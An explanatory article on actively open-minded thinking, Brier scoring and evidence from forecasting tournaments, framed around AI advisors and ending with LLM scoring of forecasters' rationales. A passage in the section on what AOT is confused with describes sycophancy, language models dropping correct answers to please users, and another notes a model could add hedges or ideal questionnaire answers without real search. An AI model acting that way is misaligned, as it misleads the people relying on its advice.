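# Training AI advisors toward actively open-minded thinking and its measurable effects

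## Actively open-minded thinking and how forecasts are scored

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is a standard for good reasoning. A person who meets it looks for evidence against a favoured conclusion and for alternatives to it, weighs what they find fairly, and ends up as confident as the search justifies. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the theory in his 1985 book *Rationality and Intelligence*. Other psychologists later wrote questionnaires to measure how strongly people endorse the standard. *The Role of Actively Open-Minded Thinking in Information Acquisition, Accuracy, and Calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) found that high scorers tend to make more accurate forecasts.

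The same standard can apply to an AI advisor, a system that a person consults for a forecast, assessment or recommendation before making a decision. Today this is usually a large language model. There are three ways to change how such a system reasons. Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model, for example by adding an instruction to list reasons why the first answer could be wrong. A forecasting harness is software around the model that directs its searches, runs the same question several times and combines the results into a final estimate. It also leaves the model unchanged, but a programmer can use it to make a search for counter-evidence happen every time instead of merely requesting it. Training changes the model's numerical weights by having it imitate examples or by rewarding some outputs over others. A trained habit doesn't depend on instructions in the prompt, but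 instilling it requires data, computing power and access to the model.

### Thinking as search and inference

In the textbook *Thinking and Deciding*, Baron says that thinking begins with doubt about what to do, believe or want, and consists of search and inference. His example is a college student who has room for one more course. A friend recommends a course on the rise and fall of the Soviet Union, which is a *possibility*, or candidate answer. The friend also mentions a lot of reading and a twenty-page paper, which is *evidence*. The student thinks of the computer-science assignments due that term and realises that an easier course would be welcome. That is a *goal*, a criterion for judging possibilities, and the student discovers it only during the search. Inference uses the evidence to strengthen or weaken each possibility in light of the goals. The Soviet course becomes less appealing,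 so the student thinks of a course on American history since the Second World War and looks for someone who has taken it.

How much weight evidence has depends on a person's goals. A big, heavy car looks better to a buyer who cares about safety and worse to one who cares about fuel use. When someone is deciding what to believe, such as whether a bill will pass, the possibilities are competing beliefs, and one goal is to fit the evidence. A probability can express how strong each belief is.

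AOT is advice on how to run this process. In the conference poster *People Who Endorse Actively Open-Minded Thinking (AOT) Are Sensitive to Cues…*, Baron and High reduce it to how long to think, in which direction to search, how much weight to give what the search finds, and how confident to be.

More thinking is not always better, because search takes time and effort. Baron (1993), in *Why Teach Thinking?*, argues from decision theory that further search does harm once the expected time and effort outweigh the expected benefit. Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, says the benefit is larger when the question matters, when the thinker is unsure, and when new information has a good chance of changing the answer for the better. Suppose a buyer has nearly settled on one of two laptops, and another evening of reading reviews has a 10% chance of showing that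 the other one is better by $100. The evening is worth about $10, so most people should stop reading. If nothing in the reviews could change the choice, the evening is worth nothing. Baron's 1996 teaching note, *Actively Open-minded Thinking*, counts it as an error to search too much on an unimportant question or too little on an important one.

People seem to understand the stopping rule when the case is concrete. Baron and Streicher (2021), in *Generality of Individual Differences in Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, asked 108 adults about twenty situations in which someone already favours an option. Participants most strongly supported looking at drawbacks and alternatives when a scientist was about to publish the cause of a disease, and least when a shopper had already found a birthday gift the recipient would like. Baron said in 2018 that, with a few more assumptions, a programmer could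 turn the theory of search into software, but that nobody had yet done so.

The direction of search matters because people who receive no instructions mostly look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Psychologists call this myside bias, and it also affects how people judge evidence. Baron describes a study in which David Perkins and colleagues asked students to write down their thoughts on questions such as whether more money for public schools would significantly improve teaching and learning. Most students gave more arguments for their own side. When the researchers pressed them to try harder, the students added very few arguments for their own view but many against it, which suggests they already knew the opposing arguments and had not looked for them.

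Myside bias also affects how people weigh evidence. In an experiment that Baron cites, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people arguments on both sides of the death-penalty debate. The participants responded more to the arguments on their own side and ended up further apart than they had started. A subtler mistake is forgetting how you got the evidence. Someone who reads only like-minded columnists has selected the evidence for its conclusion and should therefore discount it, but people tend to revise their beliefs as if the columns had reached them at random.

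Confidence should depend on how much a question has been examined and how strongly the arguments favor one side. An opinion that has had little thought deserves little confidence, even if the thinker had good reason to spend the time on something else. People can also rely on examination by others. For example, a citizen can rightly trust astronomers over astrologers because astronomers have standard procedures for challenging one another's claims.

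### What AOT is easy to confuse with

"Open-minded" can describe several dispositions that differ from AOT. One is openness to experience, a broad personality trait that includes fantasy, aesthetics, feelings and a taste for new activities. Keith Stanovich of the University of Toronto and Maggie Toplak of York University, who have worked on measuring AOT for decades, report in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023) that most facets of openness have no relation to AOT. They also dropped older questionnaire items about enjoying "mind-twister" puzzles, because these measure a liking for mental effort, which a person can have without looking for arguments against their own opinions.

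AOT also differs from neutrality, because it requires fairness during the search but the conclusion may be very one-sided. If nearly all the evidence favours one answer, an advisor should be highly confident in that answer. An advisor that ends every answer with three points for and three against conveys too little confidence in such cases. Baron discusses this problem of "false balance" using the example of creationism in biology lessons. Baron's advice is to teach students why testing and revising conclusions works better than relying on intuition or authority, and to answer challengers respectfully but firmly.

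Agreeableness and readiness to be persuaded can look like open-mindedness, especially in conversation. An agreeable advisor shifts toward the views of the person it is talking to, whereas an advisor practicing actively open-minded thinking should change its view only in response to reasons and evidence. In Baron's framework, revising a belief too much is as much a mistake as revising it too little, and Stanovich and Toplak warn that a person whose beliefs were as flexible as possible might end up with a "pathologically unstable personality". The distinction between agreeableness and open-mindedness matters in practice for language models because many are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user even when doing so makes their answers less accurate, such as by dropping a correct answer because the user disapproves of it.

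Baron distinguishes AOT from "critical thinking" because a critical thinker may keep doubting when trust is warranted. Some survey evidence fits this distinction. In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak surveyed several hundred American adults and found that those with high AOT scores were less likely to see hidden forces behind events and also less likely to accept government claims uncritically. A general tendency to doubt would have reduced only the uncritical acceptance of government claims.

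Still, careful readers do take expressions of doubt as a sign of careful thought. Baron and High showed 100 adults eight pairs of short statements in which only one statement acknowledged the other side. The more strongly people endorsed AOT, the more they preferred the qualified version when judging how fair and how trustworthy the speaker was (correlations of 0.37 and 0.36). Judging a stranger this way is reasonable, but it is risky with a language model, because the model can easily add "it is possible that" to any sentence without having searched for anything.

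### The questionnaires

Respondents to an AOT questionnaire rate general statements about how people ought to think. The current scale by Stanovich and Toplak has thirteen statements, including "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions" and "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Answers run from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), with no neutral point. Researchers reverse the score for the second statement, so strong disagreement scores 6.

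Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used version of the scale in 1997, combining their own items with others from existing scales of dogmatism, absolutism and openness. By 2007 it had grown to 41 items. The group cut it to 30 for a 2016 battery of rationality tests, removing most of the borrowed items, and then to 13 in 2023.

The last revision also removed the word "belief". In 1999 the group had added nine items on whether people should revise their beliefs in response to evidence. Other researchers built short scales in which such items made up half or more of the total, and some of them found correlations with religiosity of around −0.6, and in one case −0.7, whereas Stanovich's group had usually found −0.25 to −0.40. Stanovich and Toplak's explanation is that secular respondents take "belief" to mean something easy to give up, such as a preference for one cola over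 another, while religious respondents think of God. When Gordon Pennycook and colleagues replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation with religious belief fell from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit that everyone who wrote the original items was secular, and that they would have spotted the problem sooner had the correlations gone the other way, which is itself an example of myside bias.

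Even the revised thirteen-item scale covers Baron's theory unevenly. None of its items is about actively searching, whereas the ten-item version that Baron and High use includes the statement "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong." Neither scale has an item on when to stop. Stanovich and Toplak acknowledge that reflectiveness and flexibility help only up to a point, and that higher is better only because most people have too little of both. That assumption may not hold for a language model, which may well deliberate for pages over a trivial question.

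A more serious limitation is that a questionnaire records what people approve of, which may differ from what they do. AOT scores predict performance on many reasoning tasks, but in the studies that Stanovich and Toplak review, they do not predict who avoids myside bias, which AOT is supposed to counter. Baron attributes this to people accepting the standard in general but making exceptions where they feel strongly. A model could likewise give the ideal response to all thirteen statements and then defend its first guess on every question. Its answers to those questions are better evidence than its questionnaire responses, and when they are forecasts, they can be scored by an established method.

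### The Brier score, calibration and resolution

Weather forecasters worked on the problem first. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, writing after more than half a century of argument over how to verify forecasts, put much of the trouble down to the lack of an agreed scale of goodness. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave his name to the measure that forecasting researchers still use most. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

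Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *x*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. (Some tournaments add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Developers can therefore use it as a reward in training.

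The score combines calibration and resolution. Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen as often as predicted, so 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

Suppose an advisor forecasts 100 events, of which 50 happen. If it gives every event a 50% chance, it is off by 0.5 each time, so its Brier score is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The advisor is perfectly calibrated, since events given a 50% chance happened 50% of the time. But its forecasts don't help anyone make a decision, because they give no reason to treat one event differently from another.

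A second advisor says 80% on half of the questions and 20% on the rest. Of the 50 events it gives 80%, 40 happen, and of the 50 it gives 20%, 10 happen. In each group, 40 forecasts miss by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04, and 10 miss by 0.8, for a squared error of 0.64. The average is 0.16. Both advisors are perfectly calibrated, so the difference between 0.25 and 0.16 comes entirely from resolution.

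The Brier score equals the score for always stating the base rate, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus resolution. The base rate is how often such events happen. Here it is half the time, so always stating it scores 0.25. The table adds two advisors who sort the questions as well as the 80/20 advisor but misstate their confidence.

| Stated probabilities | Share that happened | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
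|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on everything | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100% or 0% | 80% or 20% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 60% or 40% | 80% or 20% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

This scoring rule penalizes underconfidence as much as overconfidence. An advisor with good grounds for 80% who says 60% to seem modest loses as many points, on average, as one who says 100%. An instruction that only makes a model sound less sure can therefore raise or lower its score, depending on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident to begin with.

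Studies of calibration need many questions, because a handful of forecasts can't show whether an advisor is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated advisor gives each of ten independent events an 80% chance, the number that happen will fall anywhere from six to ten about 97% of the time.

The Brier score also leaves out part of what Baron cares about. It doesn't count the time and effort spent searching, so an advisor that reads for hours to improve its score by a thousandth looks better than one that sensibly stopped. It also measures results, whereas Baron insists that AOT concerns the processes under the thinker's control. A closed-minded forecaster can outscore an open-minded one simply by having better information. Whether AOT improves forecasts is an empirical question, which researchers have studied longest in people.

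## What the trait predicts, and what training changes, in human forecasters

### Three experiments on gathering information

Haran and colleagues studied which traits predict that people will keep looking for information before settling on an estimate, and whether the extra looking improves the estimate. They ran three online studies with American adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants filled in a short questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and measures of three other traits that might make someone persist: need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking), grit (perseverance toward long-term goals), and maximizing (holding out for the best option when a decent one is available).

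In the first study, 183 people saw a jumble of objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, on a screen for four seconds. They could look again as often as they liked. They then named the most common type, said how confident they were, and gave a range that should have an 80% chance of containing the total number of objects. Over four tasks, they named the right type 72% of the time, with an average confidence of 69%. Only 52% of their ranges contained the true total, far below the intended 80%.

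People with higher AOT scores looked more often and did better at both parts of the task. AOT explained about 6% of the variance in how often people looked, 3% in correct choices and 8% in accurate ranges. None of the three other traits predicted accuracy, and neither did the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. Age predicted looking better than any of the traits did, with older people looking more. When Haran and colleagues controlled for the number of looks, AOT's relation to correct choices disappeared and its relation to accurate ranges weakened. This suggests that high scorers did better because they looked more.

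In the second study, Haran and colleagues showed 220 new participants each display two, five or eight times, at random, instead of letting them choose how many times to look. AOT now predicted nothing, which fits the idea that high scorers do better by gathering more information, rather than by using it better. But participants had no prior opinion to defend about how many balls were on a screen, so the experiment couldn't show whether high scorers weigh unwelcome evidence more fairly.

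Randomly assigning the number of looks also gives a check on the first study. Five looks instead of two raised correct choices from 61% to 72%, so more information did cause better choices, but eight looks did no better than five. Extra looks did not improve the ranges, about 40% of which were accurate however often people looked. AOT's largest advantage in the first study was on the ranges, and it remains without a clear explanation.

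The third study was closer to ordinary forecasting. For small prizes, 200 people predicted the winners of ten National Football League games from an unnamed week of a past season. Before each prediction, they could click to see up to ten facts about the teams, one at a time. On average, they viewed about two facts per prediction, got 5.65 games right and reported 71% confidence, so they were overconfident by 14 percentage points.

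Four of the games were upsets, in which the team with the worse record won. In the other six, people who asked for more facts predicted better (a correlation of 0.31), and AOT explained about 5% of the variance in facts requested and 4% in correct predictions. High AOT scorers were also less overconfident about these six games. They reported no less confidence than others, and Haran and colleagues attribute the difference to their being right more often. In the upsets, the facts favored the team that lost. People who asked for more facts did worse (a correlation of −0.50), and high scorers also did slightly worse, though that could be chance.

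Nobody can know beforehand which games will be upsets, so a forecaster can't get the gains from the six games without risking the losses from the four. The study supports the conclusion that high scorers gather more information and follow it, which helps as long as the information is a decent guide to the outcome.

### A small correlation in forecasting tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament between university teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, won. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed two years of forecasts by 743 of the project's volunteers on 199 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the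 end of January 2012. They scored people relative to others who had answered the same question, so that choosing easy questions wouldn't make anyone look more skilled.

The table gives the correlation of several measures with the Brier score. A negative correlation means that people who scored higher on the measure tended to make smaller errors. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variance explained.

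| Measure | Correlation with Brier score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | −0.30 | 9% |
| Deliberation time | −0.30 | 9% |
| Intelligence | −0.22 | 5% |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 | 5% |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | −0.17 | 3% |
| AOT | −0.10 | 1% |

A correlation of 0.10 is small. Of two of these forecasters picked at random, the one with the higher AOT score would be more accurate about 53% of the time, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, compared with 57% for intelligence and 66% for forecasts per question. AOT accounts for about 1% of the variance in accuracy, and some of that overlaps with other measures. In a regression that included intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, AOT was not a significant predictor. In a larger model of all the measures, its coefficient was −0.07, with a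 confidence interval from −0.13 to −0.01.

The true relation between AOT and accuracy may be somewhat stronger. The volunteers averaged 5.91 out of 7 on the AOT scale and none scored below 4, so the Project could hardly compare open-minded people with closed-minded ones. The questionnaire also had a reliability of only 0.65, where 1 means no measurement error. Correcting for noise in both the questionnaire and the accuracy scores raises the correlation only to about 0.13. The narrow range probably matters more, but it affects the intelligence tests too, since these volunteers did about as well as MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

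The tournament also gives little support to the idea that high scorers forecast better because they gather more information, a pattern that was clear in Haran's experiments with coloured balls and football games. If that were the reason, high scorers would probably spend longer on each question and revise their forecasts more often, but AOT's correlation with each of these was only 0.05. Both are crude measures of information gathering, since a forecaster can read for an hour before opening the question page.

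None of the trait correlations establishes a cause. For example, people who make more forecasts per question may be more accurate because events usually get easier to predict as the deadline approaches, so a person who revises in the last week will score well without any special skill. When Mellers and colleagues analysed only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared. They also point out that able and knowledgeable people may enjoy forecasting more and so put more effort into it.

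Teamwork is different because the Project put people into teams at random. Team members shared news articles, argued about the evidence and criticised one another's reasoning, which is much of what a person practising AOT does alone. Teams also gave their members more information and a reason to keep going. The experiment can't separate those benefits from the effect of the criticism, so it doesn't show that the behaviour works better when other people supply it.

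Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed each of the tournament's four years separately and found that AOT was not a significant predictor in any of them. This is weaker evidence against AOT than it sounds, because each year's analysis included only 182 to 348 people, and it takes nearly 800 to detect a correlation of 0.10 reliably.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence predicted accuracy in both seasons of a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, while AOT predicted it only in the first. They estimated each person's skill in three ways, which adjust differently for the difficulty and timing of the questions. Higher numbers mean greater accuracy here, so the correlations are positive. Among the 326 volunteers in the first season, in 2018, AOT correlated with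 skill at 0.15 to 0.20 (2% to 4% of the variance) and intelligence at 0.20 to 0.22. Among the 547 paid Mechanical Turk workers in the second season, in 2019, AOT correlated with skill at 0.00 to 0.04, and two tests of numerical reasoning, used as measures of intelligence, at 0.23 to 0.30.

Himmelstein and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire caused the null result. Its reliability fell from 0.64 to 0.24, which means that people's answers to the eight items were only weakly related to one another. But that drop should reduce correlations of 0.15 to 0.20 to about 0.09 to 0.12, and the observed correlations were lower still. Pay might be part of the explanation. The volunteers chose how much work to do, whereas the paid workers had to make at least five forecasts per session, and in Haran's second study AOT stopped mattering once people could no longer choose how much information to look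 for. This is a guess, and the weak link between AOT and effort in the Good Judgment Project counts against it. The null result is itself in some doubt, because Himmelstein and colleagues attributed 27% of the variance explained by all their predictors in the second season to cognitive style, for which AOT was the only measure. That share is hard to reconcile with correlations near zero.

In both seasons, once 20 questions had resolved, people's past accuracy and activity predicted their later accuracy better than all the trait measures together. This suggests that anyone who can score an advisor's past forecasts has little need to know its AOT score. Forecasting skill also lasts. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of the Project's superforecasters, the top 2% of its volunteers, kept that status from one year to the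 next.

### What an hour of training changed

The Project also assigned training at random, so it could measure the effect of training and not just a correlation. In the first year, some forecasters took a scenario module about questioning assumptions and imagining alternative futures. Others took a probabilistic-reasoning module about base rates, averaging, statistical models and common biases, and a control group got no training. The Project later combined the modules into a single course and added political material and short quizzes. Each version of the training took an hour or less.

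Training improved accuracy every year. In the first year, the average Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with either module. The improvement was 12% in the second year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions, which weakens the randomization a little, since training may have affected who attempted that many.

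The Project chose its course material to win a tournament, not to teach AOT, but much of it overlaps with AOT, as the table shows.

| Part of the training | What it asks forecasters to do | Nearest part of AOT |
|---|---|---|
| Question views, explore assumptions | Challenge their own starting view | Search for counter-evidence |
| Best and worst cases, wildcards | Imagine outcomes they had overlooked | Search for alternatives |
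| Other perspectives | Seek out other political views | Search for alternatives |
| Adjust and update | Move a forecast as far as new evidence warrants | Fair weighing |
| Predictable biases | Watch for wishful thinking, confirmation bias and the like | Fair weighing |
| Right level of effort | Spend time on the questions where it helps | When to stop |
| Comparison classes, historical trends | Start from a base rate | None |
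| Averaging, statistical models | Combine estimates and use formulas | None |
| Power players, institutional norms | Learn how political actors behave | None |

The training combined several components, so its gains cannot be attributed to any one of them. The first year's data come closest to separating them. The scenario module, which was largely AOT material, improved scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the probabilistic module, a difference that was not significant. This is the best evidence in the Project's data that teaching people to question their views improves their forecasts. It is far from conclusive, because the scenario module also taught people to make their probabilities add up and to estimate ranges.

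The Project's papers also conflict on that module. Mellers and colleagues write that probabilistic training was the most effective kind and that they carried only the most effective methods into the second year. Chang and colleagues report that the two groups were equally accurate and that the Project merged the modules.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts marked with comparison classes had the best average score, 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts with a ticked box. Those marked with "other perspectives", one of the principles closest to AOT, averaged 0.63. Forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so this worse score could be because they sought out other perspectives mainly on questions they found hard. Post-mortems had the worst average, 1.04, and Chang and colleagues explain that people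 normally conduct them after a bad forecast. A ticked box is also weak evidence of how someone reasoned, and researchers have since analysed the text of the explanations.

Trained forecasters outperformed untrained forecasters at the beginning of each season and at the end, about nine months later. Nine months is a safer estimate of how long the advantage lasts than AI Impacts' figure of a year or more, because people who returned for another season stayed in the same group. In the first and third years, trained people did better partly because they revised their forecasts more often. Chang and colleagues also report that training reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and resolution.

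Some longer courses have aimed more directly at AOT. Haran and colleagues describe an eight-month decision-making course by Baron and two colleagues, and a course in which David Perkins and colleagues taught students to search for arguments on both sides of an issue. Both courses improved the students' thinking, but Haran and colleagues leave open whether such courses would also improve forecasts.

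### Asking people to consider the opposite

A much lighter intervention, which psychologists call "considering the opposite", is to ask people why an answer might be wrong just before they commit to it. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to argue against their own answers. In later experiments, other researchers asked people to look at a problem from different perspectives, to project several scenarios instead of only the most likely one, or to consider the alternative before estimating. Haran and colleagues, reviewing this work, say it had modest success in bringing confidence closer to accuracy, with people becoming less confident but no more accurate.

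Lowering confidence can still improve forecasts. Suppose someone is 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. Their Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, is 0.25. If listing counterarguments lowers their confidence to 70%, the score improves to 0.21 even though their answers stay the same. If it lowers their confidence to 50%, the score returns to 0.25 and their forecasts no longer indicate which answer is more likely. Some people also aren't overconfident to begin with. In Haran's second study, participants picked the most common object 68% of the time but reported only 63% confidence, so more doubt would have made their calibration worse.

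High AOT scorers in the football study instead closed the gap between confidence and accuracy by being right more often. A plausible reason is that they gathered new facts, whereas people who only think of counterarguments rely on what they already know.

### Why high scorers still favour their own side

Tournament questions are mostly about things like missile tests or the price of gold, and few forecasters care much about the answers. AOT is supposed to matter most when people do care, yet it doesn't predict myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak call this "disconcerting", because AOT scores do predict almost every other reasoning bias they have studied.

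In a 2003 study, people asked to write arguments about contested issues wrote more for their own side, and those with high scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) did so as much as anyone. In 2007 Robyn Macpherson and Stanovich measured myside bias both in producing arguments and in judging evidence, and neither measure correlated significantly with AOT. Other researchers found the same when they had people rate the strength of political arguments.

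Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin found that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores were further apart on climate change than those with low scores, the reverse of what the theory predicts. One interpretation is that reflective people use their skills to defend their group's position. But a gap in opinion does not directly measure biased reasoning, and a later study that Stanovich and Toplak cite found neither a wider nor a narrower gap among people with high scores.

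Such a gap can also have a less worrying cause. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, surveyed 1,692 people and found that an AOT scale predicted a wide range of beliefs, including acceptance of human-caused global warming, more strongly among Democrats than among Republicans. If high scores go with greater acceptance of climate science among Democrats but make less difference among Republicans, the two parties will be further apart among high scorers, even if nobody is using open-minded thinking to defend a party line.

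Stanovich and Toplak explain the paradox by how much people have invested in a belief. They distinguish myside bias from belief bias, in which ordinary knowledge interferes with logic. Many people accept the argument "all living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things" because the conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow from the premises. High AOT scorers are better at avoiding this mistake, and they don't have to give up anything they care about to admit that the argument is invalid. Myside bias concerns convictions, which people hold with emotion and treat as part of who they are. Convictions are also harder to settle with facts. Someone can look up whether health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but no statistic can settle whether Americans spend too much on it. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that setting a conviction aside takes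 far more detachment than solving an ordinary reasoning problem.

They add that myside bias varies more between beliefs than between people, so someone who is very biased about one issue is not especially likely to be biased about another. If that is right, no personality questionnaire could predict the bias well, however good its items, because there is hardly a stable trait to predict.

Stanovich also argues that some of what psychologists count as myside bias is reasonable, because a person with good grounds for a belief should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it than of one that supports it. This weakens the case that high scorers who show the bias are reasoning badly, but it doesn't excuse all of the bias, since a person may have formed the belief without good grounds.

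Baron's explanation, that people make exceptions for their strongest commitments, likewise implies that AOT scores should be a poor guide to behaviour on politics and social policy, where motivated reasoning does the most damage. Most of the evidence that AOT improves accuracy comes from questions that don't involve anyone's identity, so it gives little reason to expect that people who endorse AOT will resist motivated reasoning when their convictions are at stake.

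Likewise, an AI advisor's good calibration on commodity prices and election dates would not show that it weighs evidence fairly on abortion or immigration. Stanovich and Toplak say that to learn how people treat evidence on a contested issue, researchers have to present evidence against a specific belief and see how they respond.

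## Signs of open-minded reasoning in written explanations

An AI advisor's answers to an AOT questionnaire would be weak evidence of how it reasons. The statements and their scoring have been in print for years, so a language model's training text probably includes them, along with a lot of writing that praises open-mindedness. Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of, and on these scales the approved answer is usually obvious. The scores predict people's behaviour only loosely, and there is even less reason to expect them to predict a model's, because the training examples that shape what it writes about good thinking may be quite different from those that shape its forecasts.

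The text an advisor writes while working on a real question is better evidence. Forecasts often come with a rationale, and many models also produce a reasoning trace, the text they write before answering. A reader can look in either for signs of open-mindedness, such as a fact that counts against the conclusion, and later check whether explanations with those signs went with better answers. Finding these signs used to take trained coders or word-counting software, but a language model can now do it for less than a cent per explanation.

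### Sixty markers in human forecasts

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to rationales from the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournament. Volunteers had submitted 424,764 rationales, but many were stock phrases such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appeared more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

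They also defined sixty patterns of reasoning, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted whether each would correlate with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. Statistical Reasoning, for example, means using past cases or data to make a forecast, and Simplification Bias means reducing a complex situation to a simple one. Actively Open Minded means being willing to seek out and reflect on contrary evidence, and to change one's mind because of it.

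OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o read each rationale together with the question, the rules for resolving it and the forecaster's probability. It scored each marker 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence and 2 for clear evidence. In one example, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, because time was running out and Kim had not signalled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. The rationale accounts well for the time remaining, which is one of the markers, but it doesn't mention anything that could restart the talks.

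After dropping ten markers that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, Karvetski and colleagues combined the other fifty into a single score by LASSO regression. Ordinary regression gives each marker a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of the marker scores comes as close as possible to the accuracy observed. With fifty overlapping markers, some of those weights would only fit chance patterns in the data. LASSO therefore adds a penalty for the size of the weights, and minimises

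Σ (observed accuracy − predicted accuracy)² + *λ* × Σ |weight|

A marker gets a weight of exactly zero unless it improves the prediction enough, and a larger *λ* raises that threshold. To test the formula on data that wasn't used to fit it, the researchers split the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four and predicted accuracy in the fifth, then repeated this for each group.

For single forecasts, accuracy was the forecaster's improvement on the Brier score of the local crowd, meaning the median of the previous eleven forecasts on that question. The composite score correlated with this measure at 0.19, compared with 0.06 for a composite built from older text-analysis methods. When the markers were averaged over a season for people with at least ten rationales, the composite correlated with the person's accuracy at 0.51 across 1,770 records, compared with 0.39 for the older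 methods. The composite therefore accounts for about 4% of the variance in accuracy between single forecasts and 26% between forecasters. The second figure is higher largely because averaging over many questions reduces the effect of luck, such as when an event with a sound forecast of 10% happens anyway.

GPT-4o may have been trained on the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015, which could have led it to give higher marks to forecasters who were right. To check, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to a separate study whose questions resolved in summer 2025, well after the model's training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 and 0.46.

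The composite is more useful for identifying bad explanations than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, accuracy rose by 0.09 across the bottom three groups, but only 0.01 across the middle three and 0.02 across the top three. A company could use such a score to send an advisor's weakest answers back for more work, but it would be a poor way to choose between two good answers.

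Some of the composite's success also has little to do with reasoning. Agreeing with a teammate had one of the largest positive weights for forecasters, but only people on teams could do so. Because teams forecast better, this marker may partly reflect whether someone was on a team.

### How little the open-minded marker adds

The table gives the weights of the markers most relevant to AOT. Each weight is the predicted change in accuracy when a marker's score rises by one standard deviation and the other markers are held constant. The two accuracy measures use different units, so weights are comparable only within the same level.

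| Marker | LASSO, per forecast | LASSO, per forecaster | Ordinary regression, per forecast | Ordinary regression, per forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively Open Minded | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Confirmation Bias | −0.010 | −0.017 | −0.011 | −0.022 |
| Simplification Bias | −0.005 | −0.036 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Extreme Confidence | −0.019 | 0 | −0.024 | −0.019 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.046 |
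| Speculative Terms | −0.007 | −0.008 | −0.009 | −0.033 |
| Wallowing in Uncertainty | 0 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.054 |

LASSO gave the Actively Open Minded marker no weight for single forecasts and a weight of 0.003 for forecasters, a twelfth of the weight on simplification. A small weight does not mean that open-mindedness is unrelated to accuracy, because overlapping markers share the weight, and LASSO tends to keep the one that predicts best and shrink the others. Confirmation Bias, defined as offering evidence for a favoured outcome without searching for evidence for any other, is nearly the opposite of AOT, so the open-minded marker may add little once Confirmation Bias is in the formula. Without the LASSO penalty, the open-minded marker weighs 0.019 for forecasters, about as much as extreme confidence or confirmation bias,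 though it still adds almost nothing for single forecasts. Its own correlation with accuracy could be larger than any of these weights suggests.

The notes are short, which is another reason for caution. Oversimplification is easier to show in one sentence than thoroughness is. The marker cleared the 1% cut-off, but a forecaster has little room in 35 words to describe a search for contrary evidence and may have searched without mentioning it.

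Two related markers, Dialectical Reasoning and Scenario Reasoning, did no better, as LASSO gave neither any weight at either level. Dialectical Reasoning covers conflicting considerations, often signalled by words like "however", and Scenario Reasoning covers several possible futures.

Words of doubt and certainty are also unreliable signs. Forecasters who used terms like "could" and "might" tended to be less accurate. Yet those who complained that a situation was too complex to forecast were slightly more accurate than others (a correlation of 0.12), which the researchers had not predicted. Extreme confidence has a negative weight, but calling an outcome inevitable or impossible has a positive one, even though the two are hard to tell apart. Some forecasters have good grounds for calling an event impossible, and a marker based only on tone can't distinguish them from the rest.

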